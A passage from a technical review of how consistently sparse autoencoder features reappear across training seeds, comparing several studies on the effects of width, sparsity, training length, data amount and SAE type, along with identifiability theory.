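fitted significantly better than one without the constant $c$. With $c$ above zero, the curve levels off, and some features would never find a partner however many SAEs one trained. The data, however, stop at nine SAEs. A feature that returns in one run out of twenty would miss all eight comparisons about two thirds of the time, so the 35% probably includes features that are rare but not unique. Paulo and Belrose themselves describe the result as applying to small numbers of SAEs.

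Training more SAEs also keeps revealing new features. If 35% of each dictionary appears in no other, each run contributes about 11,500 unique features. Nine runs would contribute about 103,000, more than three times the width of a single dictionary, not counting features shared between runs.

### Ninety-six runs

Gerasimov and colleagues (June 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, enough to estimate a reappearance probability for each feature. The SAEs all have 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and were trained on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream using the same 1 billion tokens of web text. For a feature that returns half the time, the standard error of the estimated probability is about 0.05 with 95 comparisons, versus about 0.18 with the eight comparisons in the nine-run experiment.

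The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but about 52% of features were stable (present in at least 95% of runs) and about 10% were unstable (present in at most 5%). Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the count with five different SAEs as the anchor to see how much the distribution depended on that choice.

About 38% of the dictionary, or some 6,200 features, returns between 5% and 95% of the time when the seed changes. The paper describes relatively few features as lying in the middle, which is true of any narrow band within this range but not of the range as a whole. For the overall average to be 0.75, the features in this range must return about 60% of the time on average. Sorting features into those that return and those that don't would therefore misdescribe more than a third of the dictionary.

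The distribution also shows that a failed match in one retraining is weak evidence that a feature almost never returns. In a typical second run, about 25% of the first run's features have no counterpart. The unstable group can account for only about 10 of those 25 percentage points, and most of the rest are intermediate features that would have appeared under some other seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues found the same mixture of a large stable group and a smaller but real unstable group in SAEs trained on Pythia and Gemma 2 models and at other layers. The proportions varied across settings.

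### Why 75% and 42% are compatible

Both figures describe the average overlap between two TopK SAEs that differ only in their starting weights, yet one is nearly twice the other. The experiments differ in at least five ways, and the differences don't all push in the same direction:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues | Likely effect on the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia 160M | GPT-2 | Unknown |
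| Site | MLP output, layer 6 | Residual stream, layer 7 | Lower, if anything |
| Width | 32,768 | 16,384 | Higher |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion | Lower |
| Features must match on | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only | Higher |

The entry for the site comes from Paulo and Belrose's tests, in which GPT-2's MLP features overlapped more between seeds than its residual-stream features did. Pythia didn't show this pattern. The entries for width and training length follow trends they report, in which narrower dictionaries and longer training both gave more overlap.

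The difference in counting rules probably explains a good part of the gap, but it's unclear how much. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the encoder and decoder cosines are strongly correlated, so dropping the encoder condition might not add many features. Neither paper reports the other's measure for its own SAEs, though both groups have examined enough dictionaries to do so. Applying the stricter rule to the 96 GPT-2 SAEs would show how much of the gap remains.

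Some of a dictionary would probably return under a new seed. Under Gerasimov and colleagues' rule, roughly a tenth of GPT-2 features would have no counterpart in eight other runs, compared with 35% in Pythia. The two studies agree that some features return very reliably and others hardly at all, but they differ on the size of each group. Neither set of proportions should be applied to an SAE trained on another model or with another recipe.

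### Other networks and dictionaries

Results elsewhere range from almost no overlap to almost complete overlap. One of the highest figures comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which uses an SAE to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types. The SAE has only 15 features and was trained on layer 16 of the reasoning model ORZ-7B. Across ten pairs of runs from five seeds, an average of 93.3% of features (14 of 15) matched with a cosine above 0.7. The mean cosine was 0.886, although some runs trained for twice as many epochs as others. The paper contrasts this with the 30% for Llama and attributes the difference to the small dictionary. A dictionary of 15 broad categories can evidently be reproducible, but this gives no reason to expect the same of one with thousands of narrow features.

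Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give less direct evidence, because they changed the width or the training data rather than the seed alone. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had matches in all five larger dictionaries, which had 8,192 to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

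*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a feature has a corresponding effect in an SAE from another seed, instead of relying on the feature's direction alone. In each of three settings, which included layers of the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, the study sampled 128 features from each of five SAEs and counted how many of the 640 carried over to all four other seeds. The counts were 50 (8%), 211 (33%) and 368 (57%). These percentages should be lower than an average overlap between two runs, because a feature had to carry over to all four other seeds to count. The test was the same in each setting, so the sevenfold spread must come from the networks, layers and SAEs.

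*PhysSAE* reports the lowest overlap. It trained SAEs with 512 features on small networks that had been trained to solve physics equations, using three seeds per network. The average matched cosine was 0.265 to 0.270, depending on the equation, while two random dictionaries of the same size scored 0.255. By this measure, dictionaries from different seeds were barely more alike than random ones. These SAEs use ReLU with an L1 penalty, the same design that looked almost unaffected by the seed on GPT-2, so the design doesn't guarantee agreement on every network. They were also barely sparse, with about 170 of the 512 features active at a typical point.

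*PhysSAE* nevertheless reports that the features behave similarly across seeds. Each feature had a counterpart in the other seeds that was active at similar points in space and time, with an average correlation of 0.81 to 0.86. The paper's explanation is that the activations vary along only about three to five effective dimensions out of 128, so many different sets of directions can produce the same feature strengths. That is plausible, but the correlations are harder to interpret than the cosines because the paper gives no random baseline for them. With so few effective dimensions, the best of 512 candidates could correlate strongly with almost any feature by chance.

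## Which training choices raise or lower the overlap

An SAE's width, sparsity and training time each affect how much of its dictionary reappears when it is retrained with a new seed. Some of these effects change direction from one layer to the next. The main studies reach opposite conclusions about whether TopK or ReLU with an L1 penalty produces more overlap.

### Width

Paulo and Belrose changed one setting at a time from their main Pythia set-up. Wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. The average cosine between matched features also fell, so the trend doesn't depend on the 0.7 threshold.

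Gerasimov and colleagues got a less clear-cut result. They trained TopK SAEs at three widths on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. The table shows results for the narrowest and widest dictionaries.

| Network and layer | Stable, 16,384 features | Stable, 65,536 features | Unstable, 16,384 features | Unstable, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 8.8% |
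| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% | 43.2% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 42.1% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 10 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65.3% | 58.8% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56.3% | 48.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

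The stable share is smaller in the wider dictionary in seven of the nine rows, which fits the trend Paulo and Belrose report. The unstable share rises in only five rows and falls in four. In layer 7 of GPT-2, both shares shrink because more features fall in between. In layer 4 of both GPT-2 and Pythia, the wider dictionary is more reproducible by both measures.

Layer 7 of Pythia is an exception. Its unstable share jumped from 9.6% at 32,768 features to 46.8% at 65,536. A jump that large looks more like a problem with those runs, such as many dead features, than a smooth effect of width. The table is also better for trends than for exact levels. It gives 44.7% stable features for GPT-2's layer 7 at 16,384 features, while the experiment with 96 seeds gave 52%, so the two experiments evidently differ in some setting.

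Results on artificial data suggest why width might help in one layer and hurt in another. Song and colleagues' SAE with twice as many features as the data reached a PW-MCC of 0.77, while one with only a tenth as many features as the data, too few to represent all the true features, reached 0.60. If layer 4 has more to represent than 16,384 features can cover, extra width would help there, while later layers could already have more features than they need. This is a guess, since nobody knows the true number of features in a real network.

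A wider dictionary has more stable features, even when they make up a smaller share of it. In layer 18 of Gemma, the number of stable features rises from about 11,200 to about 33,400 as the dictionary becomes four times wider. The number more than doubles in all nine rows. But a feature picked at random from the wider dictionary is usually less likely to be stable.

### Number of active features

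Letting more features be active at once lowers the overlap in most experiments. Paulo and Belrose found this for TopK autoencoders on Pythia. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 cut the stable share from 62% to 50% and raised the unstable share from 5% to 12%. Reconstruction improved, with explained variance rising from 0.862 to 0.902.

The overlap can fall much more steeply as $k$ increases. Lim and colleagues count a feature as stable if it has a match in both of two other runs. They found that about 64% of features were stable at $k=64$ and 56% at $k=128$, but almost none were at $k=256$.

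The smallest $k$ doesn't always give the highest overlap. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs at six values of $k$ from 20 to 640 and kept the value with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia 160M that was 20, the smallest value they tried. On Gemma 2 2B it was 80, so 20 and 40 must have scored lower, though this comparison used only two seeds.

They attribute such a peak to $k$ matching the number of concepts present in each activation. If $k$ is too small, the SAE has to merge or ignore some concepts. If it is too large, the SAE has room for near-duplicates, and which ones it learns depends on the seed. In their test on artificial data with 8 true features active at a time, recovery of the true features was best at $k=8$, dropping sharply at smaller $k$ and slowly at larger $k$. But the data also had 8 dimensions, so the test doesn't show whether the best $k$ follows the number of active features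 or the number of dimensions.

### Training length

Longer training raises the overlap, with diminishing returns. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main GPT-2 set-up with budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell quickly at first, to about 10% at 1 billion tokens, then levelled off near 8%, so the last tenfold increase in training removed only about two percentage points. The share of stable features was still rising slowly. Extra training apparently turns some intermediate features into stable ones but does little for those that almost never reappear across seeds.

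Lim and colleagues found that with longer training, the stable share at $k=64$ and $k=128$ changed little at first, then rose rapidly and leveled off. At $k=256$, it stayed near zero at every budget up to 1 billion tokens, so longer training did not make up for the large $k$.

Agreement also improves at different speeds for different SAE types. In Song and colleagues' runs on Pythia, BatchTopK began with lower agreement than some other types, overtook Gated SAEs, and was still improving when training stopped at 500 million tokens. The ranking of SAE types could therefore change with a larger training budget. In one of their artificial tests, a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty reached a peak agreement of 0.72 with the true features, then fell to 0.63 by the end of training.

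### Amount of data

To test how much data an SAE needs, Ghosh and colleagues (October 2026) trained SAEs on 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations in each buffer (5, 25 and 50 million tokens in total) and compared each with a reference trained on all 500 million. The table gives the percentage of features that meet the strict shared-feature rule at a cosine of 0.7.

| Network | SAE type | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
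|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia 160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia 160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Good reconstruction takes far less training data than learning features that match the reference. One measure of reconstruction is how much of the network's ability to predict the next token survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, with 1 meaning all of it. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the reference SAEs scored on average only 0.007 higher than SAEs trained on 5 million tokens and 0.002 higher than those trained on 50 million. But 98% of the features at 5 million tokens and 71% at 50 million had no strict match in the reference.

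The experiment may not isolate the effect of the amount of data. The paper says all budgets use the same number of optimisation steps, but also that each selected activation is used once. With the stated batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches, while 500 million fill about 244,000. If the small runs took fewer steps, part of the effect comes from shorter training.

For the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens of Gemma activations, only 2.2% of features were shared, although 66.6% had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings. Features can have the same partner in both matchings without meeting any minimum similarity, and the average cosine between matched decoder directions was only 0.454, an angle of about 63 degrees.

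The 66.6% agreement between the two matchings is poor evidence that the small-data SAE has already found the reference SAE's features, although it is far too high to be luck. Two unrelated random pairings of 16,384 features would agree on about one feature in total. But the two matchings aren't independent, because a feature's encoder row and decoder direction tend to resemble each other, so a weak resemblance to a feature in the other SAE often shows up in both matchings. If the runs also shared their starting weights, as the identical feature numbers in some matched pairs suggest, features that started out the same could remain each other's best match after drifting apart. One ReLU pair looks like an example. Both features are numbered 2782, but their alignment is below 0.2. One responds to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, and the other to mathematical formatting and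 LaTeX code.

### Layer and network

Early layers tend to give less reproducible dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that on Pythia the overlap was almost constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 21 SAEs on each layer of GPT-2 and found that the stable share kept growing with depth. These results differ most at the end of the network, but they don't contradict each other because they come from different models. Gemma's narrow dictionaries fit neither pattern neatly, because their unstable share falls with depth but their stable share is lowest at layer 12, the middle of the three layers tested.

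Where in a layer the autoencoder is trained has no consistent effect on the overlap. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for MLP outputs than for the residual stream on GPT-2 and SmolLM (another small open model), but not on Pythia.

Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that a larger network doesn't necessarily make SAEs less reproducible. Gemma 2 2B is more than ten times larger than the other two networks, GPT-2 and Pythia, but at 16,384 features it has the highest stable shares, 56% to 68%, compared with 34% to 51% for the other two. The low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama 3 8B may therefore be due more to the much wider dictionary than to the larger model.

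### TopK or ReLU with an L1 penalty

Paulo and Belrose compared SAE types on GPT-2 and found that ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on layer 7 of GPT-2, where 81% of their ReLU SAE's features were stable and 0.3% were unstable, compared with 52% and 9.8% for TopK SAEs with about as many active features. BatchTopK gave almost the same figures as TopK, so it makes little difference whether the limit on active features applies to each token or to a whole batch.

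The ReLU SAE reconstructs less well than the TopK SAE (explained variance of 0.833, against 0.892), so it might look reproducible only because it leaves out the difficult part of the activations. The next table therefore compares SAEs with similar explained variance. HierarchicalTopK is a variant that trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$ at once.

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
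|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

When reconstruction is equal, the difference in stability between TopK and the other types is smaller but still present. At an explained variance of about 0.86, TopK has nearly nine times as many unstable features as ReLU, although ReLU needs almost three times as many active features to reach that level. JumpReLU matches TopK's best reconstruction with a third as many unstable features. Poorer reconstruction therefore can't fully explain why the other types are more stable.

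Song and colleagues found the opposite. They trained seven types of SAE on the residual streams of Pythia 160M (layer 8, 16,384 features) and Gemma 2 2B (layer 12, 65,536 features), using 500 million tokens. For each type, they tried six sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. The table includes five of the seven types.

| SAE type | PW-MCC, Pythia 160M | PW-MCC, Gemma 2 2B |
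|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

They also give a theoretical argument that TopK SAEs should agree under ideal conditions, but the conflict is about what happens in practice.

The TopK results are compatible. On Pythia, 83% of Song and colleagues' matched TopK pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Gerasimov and colleagues' average reappearance probability was similar, at 75%, with a larger $k$ and a stricter threshold. The ReLU SAEs do well in one study and badly in the other, and this difference needs explaining.

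The two groups' ReLU SAEs differ in how reproducible they are, and the difference between the measures isn't enough to explain the discrepancy. If 81% of features have a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of other runs, the average cosine must be at least about 0.54 (0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7), even if every other cosine is zero. Song and colleagues' figure for ReLU on Pythia is 0.47. The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching makes too little difference to account for this.

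Song and colleagues' choice of settings doesn't explain ReLU's last place either, since they compared each SAE type at the best of its six settings. On Pythia, the best ReLU penalty was the strongest one they tried, so a stronger penalty might have done better. But on Gemma, the best penalty was in the middle of the range, and ReLU still came last. Training length is also an unlikely cause, because Leask and colleagues trained their L1 SAEs on only 300 million tokens of GPT-2 activations and found close counterparts for 94% of features.

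Dead and rarely active features are a more likely explanation for the difference between the two papers' ReLU results. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had more of these features than their TopK SAEs, and that these features lowered the average overlap. Only 0.3% to 0.6% of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were unstable, so hardly any can have been dead, because a dead feature is unlikely to end up in the same direction in another run. Their general set-up includes the extra loss term for dead features, which could account for the difference if they also used it for the ReLU SAEs.

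Dead features would have to be very common to explain the whole gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs. If the live ReLU features on Pythia agreed as well as the TopK features do, at 0.82, and dead ones scored about 0.15, roughly the chance level, about half the dictionary would have to be dead for the average to fall to 0.47. Reporting the overlap separately for live features, as Jedryszek and Crook do for their image SAEs, would show how much of the gap remains once dead features are excluded.

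The network may also matter. Both studies that favour L1 compared the SAE types on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. In their results, JumpReLU scores 0.49 on Pythia and 0.74 on Gemma, so the ranking can change with the network, the width, or both.

Ghosh and colleagues' data complicate this explanation. They also used Pythia and Gemma, with the same range of L1 penalties and many of the same training settings as Song and colleagues, but found more strictly shared features with ReLU than with BatchTopK at every budget. This may be partly because a strict count excludes the many BatchTopK features that fall just short of 0.7. But their comparison also changes the amount of data, probably keeps the same starting weights, and doesn't match sparsity between ReLU and BatchTopK. With the two weakest penalties, their narrower ReLU SAEs on Gemma had roughly 900 to 1,400 active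 features per token, while BatchTopK had 80 or 160.

It is unclear why L1 SAEs agree so well on GPT-2 and so poorly in Song and colleagues' runs. Finding out would require training L1 and TopK SAEs on both GPT-2 and Pythia, with one recipe and similar numbers of active features, and reporting live features separately. So far, the evidence that TopK is less reproducible than ReLU when only the seed changes comes from GPT-2, and the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

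### Changing the text

The choice of training text can affect overlap more than the seed does. On GPT-2 small, TopK dictionaries trained on different text collections tend to overlap less than dictionaries trained on the same text with different seeds, especially when one collection is much narrower than the other, as with simple children's stories and general web text. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg report similar results for embedding models.

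A failed replication on new text is hard to interpret because the change of text may have caused the failure. A dictionary can't learn a feature for legal citations from text that contains none, even if that feature reliably reappears across seeds on the original text. A group that can't get the original text should first train two dictionaries on its own text with different seeds, to measure how much they overlap when only the seed changes.

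### Comparing dictionaries of different widths

When the second dictionary has a different width, a feature without a close counterpart may be new, or it may combine things that the other dictionary represents separately. Leask and colleagues developed two methods to tell these cases apart.

Stitching inserts a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checks the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the stitched SAE counts it twice. In that case, one can replace the feature's counterparts in the smaller SAE with it. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues use decoder cosine similarity as a shortcut. On GPT-2, features with no neighbour above 0.7 in the smaller SAE usually reduced the error when added. On the Gemma Scope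 SAEs they set the cut-off at 0.4, so the same cosine similarity can mean different things in different SAEs.

In a GPT-2 SAE, 657 features (43%) had no close counterpart in an SAE half as wide. When Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of equal width, only about 6% of features lacked a close counterpart, so most of the 43% probably comes from the difference in width. When the "make sure" feature is active, error rises by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and 0.29 in the larger one, so the smaller SAE evidently fails to capture something in those inputs.

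The second method is to look for features that combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. It has 2,304 features and uses about four of them to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein breaks down into parts that include scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. To check the labels, they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

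The parts also resemble the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features trained directly on GPT-2's activations. A feature that seems missing from a narrower dictionary may therefore still be there in parts, although the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Someone who looks for an Einstein feature in a small dictionary and finds nothing above 0.7 should also check whether a few of its features add up to the Einstein direction.

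## Why separate runs settle on different features

Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the SAE loss, which is non-convex and has many local optima. They add that one might still have expected these optima to share more features. Most research on the causes of seed dependence is about why they don't.

### Local optima and the TopK step

A loss is convex if the midpoint between any two sets of weights never has a higher loss than the average of their two losses. An SAE's loss is not convex. A trained SAE and a copy with its features shuffled have the same low loss, but averaging their weights turns every decoder direction into a blend of two unrelated features, and the reconstruction gets much worse. The loss would be non-convex even if every run found the same features, so non-convexity makes disagreement between runs possible but doesn't predict how much they will disagree.

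TopK also makes the SAE discontinuous. Suppose $k$ is 2 and three features have strengths 5, 4.01 and 4.00. If a tiny change in the weights lifts the third above the second, the second drops from about 4 to zero and the third jumps from zero to about 4. Only the $k$ strongest features contribute to the reconstruction and receive gradients from its error. A small difference in strength early in training could therefore determine which of two competing features develops.

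Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that the hard limit on active features is the main source of seed dependence on GPT-2, because TopK and BatchTopK gave nearly the same results there. The jump in the activation function is a less convincing explanation. JumpReLU also has this jump but produced a third as many unstable features as TopK at the same reconstruction quality. ReLU has no jump, yet its features agreed least across runs in Song and colleagues' experiments.

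Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) report an experiment in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that tests whether these properties are enough to make runs diverge. They built 768-dimensional artificial activations, each combining 40 of 4,096 known directions, and trained SAEs that keep the 40 feature strengths with the largest absolute values. One version has an encoder that refines its answer over five steps instead of computing it in one. Separate runs of that version agreed almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.999 between matched features, although its loss is non-convex and its sparsity step is discontinuous. Neither property makes runs diverge when the data have a single sparse explanation and the encoder can find it.

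On activations from Pythia 160M, the same five-step encoder cut the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but agreement between runs fell from 0.858 to 0.797. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, meaning that a better solution exists but training fails to reach it. The result is also consistent with real activations having many sparse explanations of similar quality, in which case a better encoder could reach a different one in each run.

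### When only one answer exists

Song and colleagues ask under what conditions two runs would have to agree. Their starting point is the spark condition, which a dictionary $A$ satisfies at sparsity $k$ if no activation can be written in two different ways using at most $k$ features each:

$$A f = A f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' \quad \text{whenever } f \text{ and } f' \text{ have at most } k \text{ non-zero entries}$$

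The difference between two such lists has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so the condition means that any $2k$ features are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). This is impossible in a 768-dimensional space once $2k$ exceeds 768. The largest $k$ that Song and colleagues tried on Pythia 160M was 640, so no dictionary could have satisfied the condition at that value.

They then adapt a theorem that Hillar and Sommer published in 2015. For a dictionary of width $F$, there is a set of

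$$n = k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

sparse lists with the following property. Suppose two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition, and both reconstruct the activations that come from these lists exactly, with at most $k$ active features each. Then the two dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scale of their features. Having more features than dimensions therefore doesn't by itself prevent a unique answer.

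In practice, datasets are far too small to meet the condition on the data. In Song and colleagues' main artificial test, $F$ is 16 and $k$ is 3. There are 560 ways to choose three features out of 16, so the example set has 3 × 560² = 940,800 members, but the test used only 50,000 samples. For a Pythia SAE with 16,384 features and $k$ = 20, the same formula gives about $10^{133}$ members, compared with 500 million training tokens.

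The theorem thus doesn't formally cover even the artificial test, where TopK SAEs still scored 0.97 against the true features. The number of examples it requires is sufficient, but fewer may be enough. The artificial test's 50,000 samples include each combination of three features about 90 times. Nelson and colleagues' artificial data had far more possible combinations than samples, and their five-step SAEs still agreed. But those combinations were random, so each feature appeared with many different others. In real text, some concepts almost always occur together, which makes them harder to separate.

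The theorem also requires zero reconstruction error. The TopK SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment leave about 11% of the variance unexplained.

Song and colleagues prove that the spark condition follows from a "round-trip" property, which means that decoding any sparse list into an activation and then encoding that activation returns the same list. If two different lists gave the same activation, the encoder would have to return both, but it returns only one. The authors derive the round-trip property from zero error and a requirement that every possible sparse list occurs as the code of some training activation. No finite dataset can meet this requirement, because there are infinitely many such lists.

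Trained dictionaries may also violate, or nearly violate, the spark condition. Most SAEs can't give a feature a negative strength, and Nelson and colleagues note that their dictionaries often contain pairs of features pointing in nearly opposite directions. A single pair of exactly opposite features violates the condition at any $k$.

In the 2025 preprint of *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues wrote that TopK training "directly optimizes for the mathematical prerequisites" of the theorem. They were more careful in the version published in 2026. There they presented the conditions as sufficient, stated that nobody can verify the example-set condition on real data, and treated high agreement on language-model activations as empirical evidence, not as something the theorem guarantees.

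Nelson and colleagues prove a version that tolerates some error. Their condition on the dictionary applies only to features that the SAE uses on the data, which must be close to perpendicular when they occur in the same activation or in any two activations. The features must also appear in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. If two SAEs meet these conditions and have low error, their dictionaries and feature strengths are similar, and the remaining differences vanish as the error goes to zero. This version is closer to practice, but it doesn't predict how similar two dictionaries should be at the error levels of real SAEs.

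They also prove that two SAEs can share a dictionary, reconstruct equally well and still activate different features on the same input. On Pythia 160M, matched features from two TopK runs had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.81. But only about 40% of the features that fired in either run for a given input activation fired in both.

These theorems give conditions under which runs agree, so when two runs disagree, at least one condition must have failed. They don't explain why TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia rather than 0.6 or 0.95, or why ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did worse in the same study. Song and colleagues say a comparable theorem for L1 would need new techniques, but the lack of a theorem isn't evidence that L1 training has no unique solution.

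### Too many features, too few, and rare concepts

The conditions can fail when the width of the SAE doesn't match the number of features in the data. Song and colleagues gave one SAE twice as many features as the data, and it scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 between runs. If each learned feature is paired with its closest true one and the pairs are ranked by similarity, the similarity stays high well past the 80th pair, although the data has only 80 features. The surplus features are evidently near-duplicates, which also come close to violating the spark condition.

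An SAE with fewer features than the data has to leave some out. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 features on data with 800, and the two scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60. If each run picked 80 of the 800 true features at random, two runs would share only about eight.

But these lower scores are weak evidence for the explanation, because chance probably accounts for most of both. In an appendix, Song and colleagues report a nearly identical experiment with 20-dimensional activations, which gave 0.74 and 0.62. I roughly calculate that 80 random directions in 20 dimensions would score about 0.68 against 800 true features and about 0.55 against another 80 random directions. An SAE with so few features seems to have learned blends that resemble the true features only slightly more than random directions do.

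Real concepts also differ enormously in how often they occur. Song and colleagues modelled this by dividing 800 true features into ten equal groups, with the $i$-th group appearing in proportion to $1/i$, and training SAEs with 80 features. Common groups received more than their proportional share, as the number of SAE features devoted to group $i$ was roughly proportional to $p_i^{1.34}$, where $p_i$ is the group's probability. By that formula, the most common group makes up 34% of the data and gets about 36 of the 80 SAE features. The rarest group makes up 3.4% and gets fewer than two SAE features to cover its 80 true features. A single dictionary could therefore have far too few features for rare concepts even when it has plenty for common ones.

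The prediction is that rarely active features should agree less across seeds. Song and colleagues found this in TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M:

| Activations per million tokens | Number of features | Mean cosine with match in other run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The trend is clear, but the extremes contain very few features. Agreement averages 0.83 over the whole table, and it would rise only to about 0.89 if every feature below 1,200 activations per million agreed as well as those in the next row. Differences in frequency can therefore account for about a third of the gap between this average and perfect agreement. More than half of the gap comes from the middle row, which contains features of ordinary frequency.

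Other studies also find that frequently active features tend to return in other runs, with many exceptions. Paulo and Belrose found that their most frequently active features returned in all eight other runs and their least active ones in none. Yet a significant number of the features without partners were active more often than features that returned every time. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. At 0.18%, a feature gets about 1.8 million examples over 1 billion training tokens, so a shortage of examples can't be the problem for a typical unstable feature. It could be the problem for the 127 features in the top row of the table, which were active roughly 50 to 1,200 times over 500 million tokens.

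Paulo and Belrose also considered feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that fit it because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words starting with L might stay off on "lion" if the SAE also has a lion feature. Absorption would make runs disagree if it happened differently in each run. But it becomes more common with longer training and with fewer active features, and both of those changes raised the overlap between seeds, so they conclude that it isn't the main cause. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, though the available test was designed for the residual stream and they had trained on MLP outputs.

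### A shared region with movable axes

If a network stores a position on a map, one SAE might describe it with one feature each for north, south, east and west. Another might use north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. Both can describe every position using two features at a time. If positions are spread evenly in all directions, neither set is sparser, so the loss doesn't favor either. Every run recovers the same plane, but its features can point in any direction within that plane.

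Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features arise like this, in a region with many more dimensions than two. They first measured how many dimensions the unstable features occupy, using the effective rank. Let $\sigma_j$ be the singular values of a set of decoder directions, which measure how far the set extends along each of its main axes. Then

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big), \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

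The effective rank is 100 if the directions spread equally along 100 axes, and close to 1 if they nearly all lie along one axis. A larger set of features tends to fill more dimensions, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared sets of equal size.

| Features, by reappearance probability | Effective rank as a share of 768 | In dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 0.59 | 451 |
| At most 5% (unstable) | 0.65 | 498 |
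| At least 95% (stable) | 0.81 | 621 |
| At least 99% | 0.80 | 617 |

The unstable features occupy fewer dimensions, but about 500 out of 768 is still most of the space. Any two subspaces of exactly 500 dimensions would share at least 232 of them. Some overlap between seeds is therefore unavoidable, and overlap alone is not enough to show that unstable features from different seeds occupy the same subspace.

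The unstable features in different runs evidently lie in much the same part of the space, and that part is distinguishable from where the other features lie. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this in two ways. They found the main axes of the unstable features in one run, and those axes captured nearly as much of the unstable features in another run. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions alone. Its F1 score, which combines how many unstable features it finds with how often its "unstable" labels are right, was about 0.7 and barely dropped on a different run. Labelling every feature unstable would have scored only about 0.2.

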